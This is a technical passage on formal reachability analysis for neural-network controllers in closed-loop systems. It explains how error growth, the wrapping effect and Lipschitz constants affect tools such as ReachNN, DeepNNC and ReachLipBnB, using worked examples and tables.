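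Since the factor in this case does not depend on r, a smaller initial set only delays the point at which the reachable set becomes too large. Schilling and colleagues report an extreme example in which the tool Sherlock, applied to a double pendulum, diverged after the first control step. When they cut every dimension of the initial set into 30,000 pieces, it diverged after seven steps. If the factor was roughly constant, gaining six steps from a 30,000-fold reduction implies that the set grew by a factor of about 5.6 per step. Schilling and colleagues attribute the failure to the approximate way Sherlock handles controllers with more than one output, so the example is weak evidence about the controller's steepness.

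### The runaway threshold

For a smooth nonlinear controller, the error of a straight-line model grows with the square of the set's width. Let the controller have slope −5 at zero, as before, and let its second derivative, which measures how fast the slope changes, never exceed M in size. By Taylor's theorem, the controller differs from its tangent line at zero by at most Mr²/2 over the set. With ε = Mr²/2 and no integration error,

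r(k+1) = |α| r(k) + (βM/2) r(k)².

For small r the squared term is negligible and the set shrinks. For large r it dominates and the set grows. The two regimes meet where r(k+1) = r(k), at

r* = 2(1 − |α|)/(βM).

With α = 0.579, β = 0.105 and M = 100, the threshold r* is 0.08. The table follows two computed sets, one starting below r* and one above.

| Step | Half-width from 0.05 | Half-width from 0.1 |
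|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.042 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.034 | 0.128 |
| 3 | 0.026 | 0.161 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.229 |
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.409 |
| 6 | 0.008 | 1.12 |
| 7 | 0.005 | 7.19 |
| 8 | 0.003 | 276 |

The larger set widens by only about a tenth in the first step, but its width grows more than sixfold between steps 6 and 7 and almost fortyfold between steps 7 and 8. A flowpipe can therefore look acceptable for several steps before it blows up, and the tool may stop well after the set crossed the threshold. If the controller's output is bounded, ε can't exceed the width of the output range, so the squared growth eventually ends. This plant is unstable, though, so the set keeps growing by at least 10.5% per step.

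An integration error lowers the threshold above which sets grow without bound. With a constant ρ of 0.005, the threshold falls from ±0.08 to ±0.065, and smaller sets settle at about ±0.015 instead of shrinking to zero. Once ρ exceeds 0.0084, every set grows without bound, even one that starts as a single point. The errors of the network analysis and the plant analysis may therefore cause unbounded growth together even if each is harmless alone.

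The recursion describes the computed set, and the true set may or may not grow with it. The controller u = −5x + 50x² has slope −5 at zero and a second derivative of 100. Starting from x = 0.1, its real trajectory follows the right-hand column of the table exactly, so the true set grows too. The controller u = −5x + 0.01(1 − cos 100x) has the same slope at zero and the same M, but its slope stays between −6 and −4 everywhere. Any two of its trajectories move at least 31% closer together in each step, so the true set shrinks. At r = 0.1 the straight-line model's error bound is 0.5, but this controller never differs from the line by more than 0.02.

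The second proof would have succeeded with a bound on the slope. The difference between this controller and −5x has a slope of at most 1, so ε is at most r. The recursion tolerates errors of up to 4r at this value of α, and the computed set would shrink by 32% per step. A Lipschitz bound can therefore give a tighter error bound than curvature when the set is wide, provided the tool applies it to the difference between the network and the model.

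For controllers of the form u = −tanh(Kx), steepness and curvature rise together. The second derivative of tanh(Kx) can reach 0.77K², which gives these thresholds for the same plant:

| K | True factor per step near zero, α | c at which growth begins | Runaway threshold r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.895 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.579 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.053 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| 15 | −0.472 | 0.33 | 0.058 |
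| 19 | −0.893 | 0.05 | 0.007 |

Each of these controllers brings every state between −0.95 and 0.95 back to zero. As the controller becomes steeper, the set for which a straight-line model can prove this shrinks from ±0.65 to less than ±0.01. From K = 2 to K = 10, it shrinks even though the true contraction becomes stronger, because the curvature increases faster than the margin 1 − |α|.

*Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference* (Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2019), which introduced the closed-loop version of Sherlock, lists two limitations consistent with this account. Large initial sets lead to large errors in the local polynomial or require polynomials of high degree. The method may also fail to limit the growth of the over-approximation when trajectories spread apart for a while before converging, which corresponds to |α| above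 one for some steps.

A threshold also means that shrinking the initial set can make verification succeed rather than just fail later. For the unicycle, Schilling and colleagues first proved that three of the four state variables end inside the target, but the computed range of the fourth extended slightly beyond it. They then divided the initial set into 24 boxes and proved the property for all of them in 93 seconds. Their results show that the error depended strongly on the width of the initial set, but not that the first attempt had crossed a threshold for runaway growth.

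### The wrapping effect

With several state variables, a tool adds width when it encloses a rotated or curved set in a simpler shape at every step. This is called the wrapping effect. Neher and colleagues illustrate it with a square that a linear map rotates by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the rotated square has sides √2 times as long as the square's and twice its area. The excess comes only from the corners of the box, which the square does not fill, and not from any lost dependency between variables in the calculation.

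If the box becomes the starting set for the next step, the tool also has to follow all the trajectories that begin in those corners, and their images need a larger box again. A rotation by an angle φ multiplies the side by |cos φ| + |sin φ| at each step. The true square merely turns and returns to its original position after a full circle, but the computed box does not:

| Rotation per step | Growth of the side per step | Growth after one full turn |
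|---|---|---|
| 45° | 1.414 | 16 |
| 10° | 1.158 | 199 |
| 1° | 1.017 | 480 |

Smaller steps make the result worse because the tool wraps the set more often. As the step size approaches zero, the factor by which the side grows per full turn approaches e^(2π), about 535. Moore's classic example was an oscillator whose state rotates this way.

For a linear system with several variables, a matrix A takes the place of the factor α. Revol (2022), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, shows that the widths of the boxes follow

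w(n) = |A| w(n−1) + w(b),

where w(b) is the width of the uncertainty that enters at each step and |A| is the matrix A with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The true set shrinks if the spectral radius of A, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below one. The computed box shrinks only if the spectral radius of |A| is below one, and taking absolute values removes the cancellation between positive and negative entries.

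Revol's example is a digital filter that computes each value as 1.8 times the last value, minus 0.9 times the one before, plus an input that varies slightly. The spectral radius of A is 0.949 and that of |A| is 2.208. In simulation the values settle near 14. The width of the computed interval starts at 0.1, reaches 117 after ten steps, exceeds 300,000 after twenty, and has 171 digits after 500.

Steep feedback produces a similar effect by shearing the set. Take the earlier cart with position p and velocity v under the controller u = −100p − 20v, which now samples every hundredth of a second. One control step maps the state to

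- new position = 0.995p + 0.009v
- new velocity = −p + 0.8v.

The controller pushes carts back harder the farther forward they are, so one step turns an upright square of states into a slanted parallelogram. If the square has a half-width of 1 in each coordinate, the upright box that encloses the parallelogram has a half-width of 1.8 in velocity. The gentler controller u = −25p − 10v gives a new velocity of −0.25p + 0.9v, and the half-width rises only to 1.15. The coefficient of p tilts the set, and its size is the controller's position gain multiplied by the control step, so a steeper controller tilts the set more.

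If a tool redraws the upright box at every step, the box grows in the long run by 3.4% per step under the steeper controller and by 1.9% under the gentler one. Over one second, it grows by a factor of about 27 under the steeper controller and 6.4 under the gentler one. The true sets eventually shrink by about 8% and 4% per step, respectively. Raising the gain makes the cart settle faster but also makes the computed box grow faster, even with an exact model of the controller and no integration error.

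Taylor models reduce this problem because their polynomial part can describe tilted and curved sets. Neher and colleagues explain that the tool carries the polynomial forward symbolically and uses interval arithmetic only for the remainder and higher-degree terms, which are usually small. Wrapping then affects the remainder but not the main shape of the set.

### Intervals and polynomials on the same system

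In the paper that introduced ReachNN, Huang and colleagues compared an interval enclosure of the controller with a polynomial one on the same system. The plant's dynamics are x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = ux₂² − x₁. The controller has two hidden layers of twenty neurons each, mixing ReLU and tanh units, and samples every 0.2 seconds. The task was to prove that the system reaches a target box of 0.2 by 0.25 from a square initial set with sides of 0.1.

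Both versions integrated the plant with Flow*, a program that computes flowpipes with Taylor models, but they passed it different results from the network analysis. With the interval enclosure, the flowpipe grew past the tool's tolerance within 25 steps. With a polynomial of degree three in each variable plus an error interval, the flowpipe stayed close to 100 simulated trajectories, and ReachNN took 589 seconds to prove that the system had reached the target after 35 steps.

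Since the plant, the network and the integrator were the same, the difference comes from how the controller was enclosed. The input affects this plant fairly weakly. It acts through x₂², so at x₂ = 0.5 one unit of input changes the acceleration by only 0.25. Losing the dependency was still enough to make the proof fail. Huang and colleagues do not report the network's Lipschitz constant for this example, so it shows dependency loss but not how the loss varies with steepness.

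Dutta and colleagues found the same contrast in a harder setting. Their plant, TORA, is a cart on a spring with a rotating mass. It has four state variables, and a network of 300 neurons updates its control input once per second. From an initial box only 0.01 wide in each variable, the version that passed output intervals to Flow* failed after two control steps, while the version with polynomials completed all 20. The interval version failed on all ten benchmarks in their main comparison.

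They also give the polynomial that their tool computed for TORA from a larger initial box, 0.1 wide in each variable. It is almost linear. Its linear terms vary by ±0.217 over the box, and the error interval is ±0.018. The polynomial thus expresses more than nine tenths of the variation in the control input as a function of the state, whereas an interval enclosure would treat all of it as unknown. The error ε peaked at 0.068 during the 20 steps, almost four times its initial value.

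A small ε does not guarantee a proof. On the same plant with x₂′ = ux₂² − x₁, Huang and colleagues also tested a network with only tanh units. ReachNN's error bound for it was 0.0117, lower than the 0.0151 for the mixed network, yet the result was "Unknown" after 35 steps. The two networks control the plant differently, so α differs as well as ε, and one of them may have less margin for over-approximation with the same target.

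Polynomial models also leave some dependency loss. Suppose the state's Taylor model has a remainder with half-width s. Evaluating u = −5x with ordinary Taylor-model arithmetic gives the input a separate remainder with half-width 5s and doesn't record that the two remainders are linked. After one step of the scalar loop, the polynomial part has shrunk by a factor of 0.579, but the remainder has grown by a factor of 1.631, the same as in the interval method. If the polynomial part starts with a half-width of 0.1 and the remainder with a half-width of one millionth, the remainder is larger by the twelfth step. After thirty steps, its half-width exceeds 2, even if the later steps add no new error.

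Huang and colleagues claim only that their representation partially keeps the dependencies. To slow the accumulation of remainders, Dutta and colleagues ran Flow* with an option that stores them symbolically instead of immediately merging them into a box. With ordinary arithmetic, the remainder grows faster under a steeper controller because the controller's Lipschitz constant K multiplies the uncertainty that the input inherits from the state.

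## How do tools that compute a Lipschitz constant use it?

The verifiers ReachNN, DeepNNC and ReachLipBnB evaluate a function at finitely many points and use a Lipschitz constant L to bound its values at all the points in between. If a controller's output at one state is 0.3 and L is 10, its output at any state within 0.01 of that one lies between 0.2 and 0.4. A steeper controller has a larger L. Depending on how the tool uses L, this can widen the range or increase the run time, because the tool has to evaluate the function at more points. Some ways of obtaining L can give a value below the true constant, in which case the range may be wrong and the verification unsound.

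### Multiplying the layers

*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls the layer-by-layer product the trivial bound. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and then applies an activation function to every entry. The matrix stretches distances by at most its norm ‖W‖, which for Euclidean distances is its largest singular value. ReLU and tanh never have a slope above 1, so a layer of either kind contributes a factor of ‖W‖ to the product. The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ) never has a slope above 1/4, so a sigmoid layer contributes ‖W‖/4. The bound for three sigmoid layers is therefore 1/64 of the bound for three tanh layers with the same weights.

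ReachNN computes a tighter Lipschitz bound by considering only the current set of states. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the tool starts from a box around these states, computes an interval for every neuron's input, and finds the steepest slope of the activation function on that interval. If all inputs to a tanh layer lie between 2 and 3, the layer's factor drops from ‖W‖ to 0.07‖W‖. In a ReLU layer, the tool deletes the rows of W for neurons whose output is zero throughout the box. It then multiplies the layers' factors to get a local Lipschitz bound. Since the tool applies the largest slope in a layer to the whole layer, a single tanh neuron whose input can be zero raises the layer's factor to ‖W‖ again.

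The product is loose because it assumes the worst case in every layer at once. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, give a small example with two inputs and two hidden ReLU neurons:

- h₁ = max(0, 4x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + x₂)
- output = h₁ + 2h₂

They measure distance by adding up the absolute changes in all coordinates. A unit change in x₁ can change h₁ by 4 and h₂ by 1, so the first layer's factor is 5. The second layer's factor is 2, its larger weight, and the product is 10. However, the weight of 2 applies only to h₂, which changes by at most 1. Multiplying each neuron's change by the size of its own output weight lowers the bound to 4 + 2 = 6. When both neurons are active, their effects on the output have opposite signs, and a refinement that accounts for this lowers the bound to 4.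 That is the true constant, since the output changes by 4 per unit of x₁ wherever only the first neuron is active.

The gap can be much larger in a wide layer. Consider a controller with one input and 100 hidden ReLU neurons,

u = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.01) + max(0, x − 0.02) − …,

with signs that continue to alternate. As x increases from zero, the output rises with slope 1 over a distance of 0.01, stays flat over the next 0.01, and so on like a staircase with sloping steps. Its true constant is 1. Each of the two layers consists of 100 weights of size 1 and has norm 10, so the product is 100.

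### Tighter bounds from semidefinite programming

LipSDP, the convex-optimisation method that Fazlyab and colleagues developed, analyses all layers together. For a network with one hidden layer, take two inputs that differ by Δx. Let Δvᵢ be the difference between the two inputs to hidden neuron i, and Δhᵢ the difference between its outputs. The slope of ReLU, tanh or sigmoid always lies between 0 and 1, so Δhᵢ lies between 0 and Δvᵢ, and therefore

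Δhᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δhᵢ) ≥ 0.

LipSDP gives each neuron a non-negative weight λᵢ and looks for weights and a number ρ such that

‖Δu‖² + Σ λᵢ Δhᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δhᵢ) ≤ ρ‖Δx‖²

for all possible vectors Δx and Δh, including combinations that the network never produces. For the real network the sum is never negative, so ‖Δu‖² is at most ρ‖Δx‖², and √ρ is a Lipschitz constant. The inequality is equivalent to a condition on the eigenvalues of a matrix. A semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem, can find the smallest ρ that satisfies it. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, states the general version for activation slopes between any two numbers α and β.

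For the staircase controller, this program gives a bound of 50, which is half the product but still 50 times the true constant. The program uses only the weights and ignores the biases, which determine where each neuron switches on. A network with the same weights but different biases could have a slope of 50, with all 50 positive neurons active and all 50 negative ones inactive, so no method that ignores the biases can prove a smaller bound.

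Restricting the analysis to a small region lets the bound account for the biases, which help determine which neurons are active there. For x between 0.102 and 0.108, 11 of the 100 neurons are active. ReachNN's procedure deletes the other rows of the first layer, which lowers that layer's norm to √11 and the product of the layer norms to about 33. A local version of LipSDP can fix each neuron's slope at 0 or 1, which gives the exact local Lipschitz constant of 1.

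The original LipSDP paper also proposed a tighter variant that uses a dense matrix of multipliers instead of one weight per neuron, but *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) reports that later work disproved its soundness. According to *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025), the diagonal version described above avoids the known counterexamples.

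LipSDP's main drawback is the computation it requires. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that LipSDP gives the least conservative bounds of any polynomial-time method, but that even its faster variants scale much worse than the product of norms. One variant, ECLipsE, splits the large program into a sequence of small ones, and Wang and colleagues report that its bounds are nearly as tight. They also describe EP-LipSDP, which rewrites the program as an eigenvalue problem and keeps the optimal bound.

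*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) extends the sequential approach to local bounds. Its algorithm passes through the network once and narrows each neuron's slope range for the given input region. The amount of computation grows linearly with depth. In the experiments, the bound on a very small region approached the norm of the network's Jacobian at the centre, which is the smallest valid bound there.

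The Lipschitz constant can also be computed exactly for small networks. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) does this for networks built from piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU. The algorithm splits the input region until the network is linear on each piece, where the Lipschitz constant is a matrix norm, and discards pieces that can't contain the maximum. The running time is exponential in the worst case, but a user can stop the algorithm at any time and still get valid upper and lower bounds. The lower bound initially comes from Jacobians at random points. It takes little computation, and comparing it with a large product bound shows how much the product bound could overestimate the constant. For larger networks, *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) cites methods that bound the Jacobian directly and refine the result by splitting, which gives nearly exact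 local bounds.

Controllers in closed-loop verification benchmarks tend to be relatively small, with two to twelve inputs and at most a few hundred neurons, so they are good candidates for methods that compute tighter Lipschitz bounds. The following tools differ greatly in how much they would gain from these methods.

### ReachNN's polynomial and its error bound

At each control step, ReachNN replaces the network κ with a polynomial and an error interval:

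1. Enclose the current set Xᵢ in a box.
2. Evaluate the network on a coarse grid in the box and build a Bernstein polynomial P from the values.
3. Compute a local Lipschitz bound L over the box.
4. Use L to find a valid error bound ε for P over the box.
5. Pass P(x) + [−ε, ε] to Flow*, which integrates the plant.

For a function f on the interval from 0 to 1, the Bernstein polynomial of degree d is

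P(x) = Σ f(k/d) · C(d, k) · xᵏ(1 − x)ᵈ⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to d,

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of d. The factor multiplying f(k/d) is the probability of getting k heads in d tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability x. So P(x) is an average of f over grid points, with most of the weight on those near x. With several variables, the polynomial uses a separate degree dⱼ for each and multiplies the corresponding factors. It needs only function values, so it works for ReLU networks despite their kinks.

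The coin-tossing picture also explains the first error bound. The fraction of heads has mean x and a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√d). Since f changes by at most L times the distance, its average over the grid points differs from f(x) by at most L/(2√d). For a box with m variables and sides uⱼ − lⱼ, the bound that Huang and colleagues derive is

ε = (L/2) · √(Σ 1/dⱼ) · (longest side).

The tool can compute this error bound before it evaluates the network. For a polynomial of degree 3 in each variable on a 0.1 by 0.1 box, the bound is 0.041L, which is 0.38 for L = 9.34 and 16 for L = 390. Reducing the bound to 0.01 at L = 9.34 would require a degree above 4,300 in each variable, or about 19 million terms.

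In the earlier scalar loop with u = −5x, the controller error could reach 0.8 times the controller's range before the computed set started to grow. With one variable, the a priori error bound at degree d is 1/√d times that range if L is the true constant, so degree 2 is enough. If L is twice the true constant, the required degree is 7, and if L is ten times too large, it is 157. The actual error is zero in all three cases, because the Bernstein polynomial of a straight line is the line itself. A loose bound on L can therefore make the flowpipe keep growing even when the polynomial reproduces the controller exactly.

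### Checking the polynomial by sampling

Huang and colleagues find the a priori bound too conservative in practice and use a second one. The tool divides the box into a fine grid, with pⱼ cells along side j, and compares the polynomial with the network at the centre c of each cell. For any other state x in the cell,

|P(x) − κ(x)| ≤ |P(x) − P(c)| + |P(c) − κ(c)| + |κ(c) − κ(x)|.

The middle term is the misfit at the centre, which the tool has measured. If P and κ both have Lipschitz constant L, each of the outer terms is at most L times half the cell's diagonal. Together they give

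ε = L · √(Σ ((uⱼ − lⱼ)/pⱼ)²) + (largest misfit at any centre).

Huang and colleagues rely on a 1987 result on Bernstein polynomials for the Lipschitz constant of P. But with several variables and Euclidean distances, P can be somewhat steeper than the function it approximates. For example, √(x² + y²) has Lipschitz constant 1, but on the unit square its Bernstein polynomial of degree one in each variable is x + y − 0.59xy, which has slope √2 at the origin. No partial derivative of P can exceed L, so the Lipschitz constant of P is at most √m·L, where m is the number of state variables. Multiplying the first term of the error bound by (1 + √m)/2 corrects the proof. A formal guarantee needs this correction, although the factor is only 1.21 for two state variables and 1.5 for four.

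The user chooses a precision for the first term, and the tool sets the number of cells along each side to

pⱼ = L(uⱼ − lⱼ)√m / precision,

rounded up. The total number of samples is the product of the pⱼ, so it grows as L to the power m. The table gives the number per control step for a box with sides of 0.1 and a precision of 0.01.

| L | Samples with two state variables | Samples with four state variables |
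|---|---|---|
| 9.34 | 18,000 | 1.2 billion |
| 100 | 2 million | 16 trillion |
| 390 | 30 million | 3.7 quadrillion |

Building a polynomial of degree 3 in each of two variables takes only 16 evaluations of the network, so almost all the time goes into checking it. Huang and colleagues name the number of samples as the main reason ReachNN is slower than other tools. On one ReLU benchmark with two state variables, ReachNN took 3,184 seconds, while Sherlock proved the same property in 41 seconds. They say the error estimate is conservative because it uses only the network's Lipschitz continuity, and they shorten the run time by evaluating the cells in parallel.

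A tighter bound on L would reduce these counts. A bound 2.5 times too large, like the product in the example by Badings and colleagues, multiplies the number of samples by 6 with two state variables and by 39 with four. The width of the flowpipe enters the formula in the same way as L, so doubling it multiplies the samples needed for the next step by 4 with two variables and by 16 with four. A growing flowpipe therefore also slows the tool down.

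When the number of samples becomes impractical, the user has to accept a coarser precision, which widens the bounds on the output. With L = 100 and about a million samples on the same box, the first term is 0.014 for two state variables. For four state variables, the grid has only 31 cells per side and the first term is 0.65, which is not much better than no information for an output between −1 and 1.

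Badings and colleagues have to choose a grid in a similar way, although they don't compute reachable sets. They verify controllers for systems with random disturbances by training a second network, called a certificate, whose value must decrease on average at every step. Their verifier checks the decrease at grid points and requires a margin of K times the mesh size, where K is the product of the certificate's Lipschitz constant, the plant's Lipschitz constant, and L + 1. If L rises from 10 to 100, K grows by a factor of about 9.2, and the mesh must be finer by the same factor to keep the same margin. With two state variables, this means about 84 times as many cells, although the verifier saves some work by refining only the cells where the check fails.

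### The misfit that sampling cannot remove

Huang and colleagues prove that the sampled error bound converges to the polynomial's actual largest error as the grid becomes finer. More samples can make the first term, which contains L explicitly, as small as the user likes, but they don't change the difference between the polynomial and the network, which may be large if the network is steep.

The table compares the a priori error bound for a degree-3 Bernstein polynomial with its actual largest error in approximating the controller u = tanh(Lx) on the interval from −0.05 to 0.05.

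| L | Samples for a precision of 0.01 | A priori bound | Actual misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.29 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2.9 | 0.49 |
| 400 | 4,000 | 11.5 | 0.81 |

At L = 10, sampling lowers the error from 0.29 to about 0.02, and most of the remaining error is the unavoidable misfit of 0.011 plus the chosen precision. At L = 400, sampling lowers the error from 11.5 to 0.82, which is only slightly better than the error of 1 from a plain interval from −1 to 1. The error stays large because the controller switches almost abruptly from −1 to 1 in the middle of the input interval, and a cubic polynomial can't fit that switch closely.

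Raising the degree d of a Bernstein polynomial reduces its error slowly. For a smooth function, the error eventually falls in proportion to 1/d, so doubling the degree only halves it. At L = 100, bringing the error below 0.05 would take a degree well above 100. Splitting the box is more effective because the controller is nearly constant on most of the pieces.

A large L does not always produce a large misfit. The linear controller u = −100x has L = 100 but no misfit, because its slope never changes. The misfit depends on how much the slope varies within the current box, and the first term depends on the computed bound for L, so either can be large when the other is small.

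In the benchmarks by Huang and colleagues, the first term, which contains L, often dominated. They plotted three networks that control the same two-variable plant against their polynomials over a 0.2 by 0.2 box. The differences were around 10⁻¹² for the ReLU network and 10⁻⁴ for the sigmoid and tanh networks. The error bounds ReachNN used to verify these networks were 0.009, 0.020 and 0.019, at least a hundred times larger, though they may come from later and wider sets. For four of the six ReLU networks, the reported bound was within 10% of the chosen precision, which suggests that the polynomial fitted almost perfectly and that nearly the whole interval came from the first term.

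A large L therefore makes ReachNN slower if the user requires fine precision, and makes its reachable sets wider otherwise. With the corrected factor, the guarantee holds in both cases because the tool computes L as an upper bound rather than estimating it from samples.

### DeepNNC's search over initial states

For a fixed time t, DeepNNC, the tool by Zhang and colleagues, treats each state variable as a function φ of the initial state. It searches the initial set X₀ for the smallest and largest values of φ, which are the limits of the reachable set in that variable. To evaluate φ, the tool runs the whole closed loop from one initial state up to time t. Every search starts from X₀ rather than from a set propagated from the previous control step, so no error carries over from earlier steps, and neither dependency loss nor the wrapping effect can accumulate.

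The tool finds the smallest value with a method called Lipschitzian optimisation. Suppose there is one uncertain initial variable, and the tool knows φ at two points a and b. If φ has Lipschitz constant K, its graph can't fall below a line of slope −K that starts at the left point, or below a line of slope K that ends at the right one. The two lines cross at height

R = (φ(a) + φ(b))/2 − K(b − a)/2,

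and φ can't be smaller than R anywhere between a and b. The tool evaluates φ at the position of the crossing, which divides the interval in two, and repeats the calculation on whichever interval now has the lowest R. It stops when the lowest R is within a tolerance ε of the lowest value of φ that it has seen.

With several uncertain variables, the tool nests the searches. Each evaluation for the first variable is a complete search over the remaining ones, so k evaluations per variable require about kⁿ runs for n variables. The method treats the network and the plant as black boxes, which Zhang and colleagues present as one of its main advantages.

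DeepNNC estimates K, the Lipschitz constant of the whole closed loop up to time t, by multiplying the steepest slope between neighbouring samples by a safety factor r greater than 1. It does not use the value from the closed-loop Lipschitz theorem. A second version estimates a separate constant for each interval from the nearby slopes and the interval's length.

Zhang and colleagues show that the estimate exceeds the true constant in the limit of infinitely many samples. In their soundness theorem, they also claim that a user can stop the search at any iteration and still have an over-approximation. The proof treats R as a true lower bound, which requires the estimate to be valid on the interval that contains the minimum, and finitely many samples don't guarantee this. Even the limit argument requires samples close together everywhere, but the search concentrates them where φ appears low.

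A small example shows how the guarantee can fail. Let φ(x) = x for initial states between 0 and 1, except for a narrow dip between 0.55 and 0.65 where φ falls to −0.5. With r = 1.5 and a tolerance of 0.05, the search goes as follows:

1. The values at the two ends are 0 and 1, so the observed slope is 1 and the estimated constant is 1.5. The lines cross at height −0.25 above x = 0.167.
2. The tool evaluates φ(0.167) = 0.167. All observed slopes are still 1, so the estimate doesn't change.
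3. Both new intervals have R = −0.042. The lowest observed value is 0, the difference is within the tolerance, and the search stops.

The tool computes a lower bound of −0.042 for φ, but the true minimum is −0.5. It missed the slopes of up to 23 inside the dip because no sample fell there. If the avoid set began at −0.3, the tool would classify an unsafe system as safe.

Other choices of r or of the starting points would catch this dip, but not every dip. For any finite set of samples, another function matches all of them and dips lower between two of them. Only a proven limit on the slope can rule out such a function, and a tool that treats the system as a black box cannot prove one. The risk is greatest with steep controllers, which can send a narrow band of initial states along a very different path.

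Replacing the estimate with a proven constant would restore the soundness theorem, but it would require too many simulation runs to be practical. The gentler car controller has a Grönwall constant of about 1.3 million, so with a tolerance of 0.01, neighbouring samples near the minimum would have to be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ apart. If φ were nearly flat across an initial interval 0.1 wide, that spacing would require more than six million runs for a single variable. For the steeper car controller, the constant is above 10¹⁰⁶.

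DeepNNC's measured speed depends on avoiding such constants. It finished each of the six benchmarks in under four seconds, and Zhang and colleagues report average speedups of 768 times over the second version of ReachNN, 56 times over Verisig 2.0 and 37 times over Sherlock. The comparison is uneven because the other three tools use proven enclosures.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the areas of the computed sets with the area covered by simulated trajectories from a grid of 1,000 initial states. DeepNNC's areas were 1.8 to 2.7 times the simulated area on five of the six systems they list, and about 26 times on the other. Every competing tool produced larger areas than DeepNNC. All the simulated states lay inside the computed sets, which is encouraging, but states reached from a small region between the grid points could still lie outside. In its published form, DeepNNC is best seen as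 an efficient search for extreme behaviour. A large closed-loop constant can make its results unsound, and correcting for this takes more computation time.

### ReachLipBnB's directional bounds

ReachLipBnB also combines point evaluations with a Lipschitz constant, but it uses a proven one and covers only one control step at a time. For linear discrete-time plants with next state Ax + Bκ(x), Entesari and colleagues ask how far the next set extends in a chosen direction c, which amounts to finding the minimum of

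J(x) = cᵀ(Ax + Bκ(x))

over the current set. They compute the Lipschitz constant L_J of this expression with an extension of LipSDP that includes A and B in its matrix inequality. Their version uses one multiplier per neuron, so the counterexamples to the dense variant do not apply to it.

The tool then searches for the minimum by branch and bound. The value of J at the centre of a box is an upper bound on the minimum over that box. Every point in the box is within half the diameter of the centre, so the centre value minus L_J times half the diameter is a lower bound. The tool splits the boxes with the lowest lower bounds along their longest sides and discards every box whose lower bound is above the best value found. It stops when the global upper and lower bounds differ by less than a tolerance ε.

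A box needs no further splitting once its diameter is at most 2ε/L_J. In the worst case, the number of boxes therefore grows as (L_J/ε)ⁿ for n state variables, the same kind of growth as in ReachNN's sampling. Discarding boxes avoids most of this splitting. On a system with two state variables, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 could have multiplied the number of branches by 10,000, but the number rose only from 1,100 to 8,800.

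The relevant constant is the closed loop's, so a steeper controller does not always require more boxes. In the scalar loop, this constant is 0.579 under u = −5x and 1.000 under u = −x. Saturation weakens this advantage. Under u = −tanh(5x), the controller's slope ranges from −5 to 0 over the whole line, and the closed-loop constant is 1.105. Entesari and colleagues use a local version of LipSDP, which can exclude saturated states if the current set does not contain them.

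Once the search finishes, the computed set extends beyond the exact range of the map by at most ε in each chosen direction, whatever the value of L_J. In the error recursion, the tool therefore adds a fixed ε at every step. For the scalar loop with u = −5x and ε = 0.01, the computed interval would settle at about ±0.024.

With several state variables, the tool still has to enclose the next set in a box, so the wrapping effect remains. To limit it, Entesari and colleagues simulate some trajectories, use principal component analysis to find the directions in which the simulated states vary most, and align the box with them. A poor choice of directions makes the box larger, but the box still contains the whole next set because the tool proves the limits in whatever directions it uses.

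Entesari and colleagues tested the effect of steepness by training a second network for the two-variable system with a method that lowers its Lipschitz constant. At ε = 0.001, the number of branches fell from 8,800 to 2,900, but the running time fell only from 1.52 to 1.23 seconds. Comparing the times at different tolerances suggests that about 0.9 seconds of each run did not depend on the branching. They do not report the two Lipschitz constants, so the results cannot be used to calculate how quickly the number of branches falls as the constant does.

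A large L_J makes this tool slower, but does not widen the reachable sets or make them unsound as long as the search runs to completion. The tool's scope is narrow because the matrix inequality requires the next state to be linear in the current state and the control input, which excludes the car and most of ReachNN's benchmarks.

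## Why do tools that never compute a Lipschitz constant still depend on it?

Verisig, POLAR, CORA, JuliaReach, NNV and CROWN-Reach never compute a Lipschitz constant for the controller. They build a model of the network from its weights, usually one layer at a time. A large Lipschitz constant L can still widen the reachable sets they compute. A steep network turns a small set of states into wide ranges of neuron inputs, and simple functions fit a neuron poorly over a wide range. Later layers then multiply the error, sometimes by as much as the layer-by-layer bound on L.

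### One steep neuron

The controller u = tanh(ax), a single neuron whose Lipschitz constant is its input weight a, shows the first effect. Suppose the current set runs from −r to r, and a tool models the controller by the tangent line u = ax plus a remainder. The second derivative never exceeds 0.77a² in size, so the remainder is at most half of that times r²:

ε = 0.385a²r².

The tool arrives at this number without asking for a Lipschitz constant, yet the constant appears in it squared.

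The neuron's input ax ranges from −ar to ar, so the error depends only on the product ar. A neuron ten times as steep therefore causes the same error as a set ten times as wide. The table gives the half-width of the error interval for a plain interval and for three straight-line models. The zonotope rule, which several tools use, sets the line's slope to the smaller of the neuron's slopes at the two ends of the range. The last column gives the smallest error any straight line can achieve.

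| ar | Plain interval | Tangent line, Taylor remainder | Zonotope rule | Best straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.096 | 0.069 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.385 | 0.34 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.54 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 9.6 | 1.00 | 0.48 |

At ar = 0.5, all three lines are much better than the interval. At ar = 5, the Taylor remainder is almost ten times the width of the interval, even though the output stays between −1 and 1. The zonotope rule produces a nearly flat line, so the tool loses the relation between state and input, as the interval method does. Even the best line misses the neuron's output by up to 0.48.

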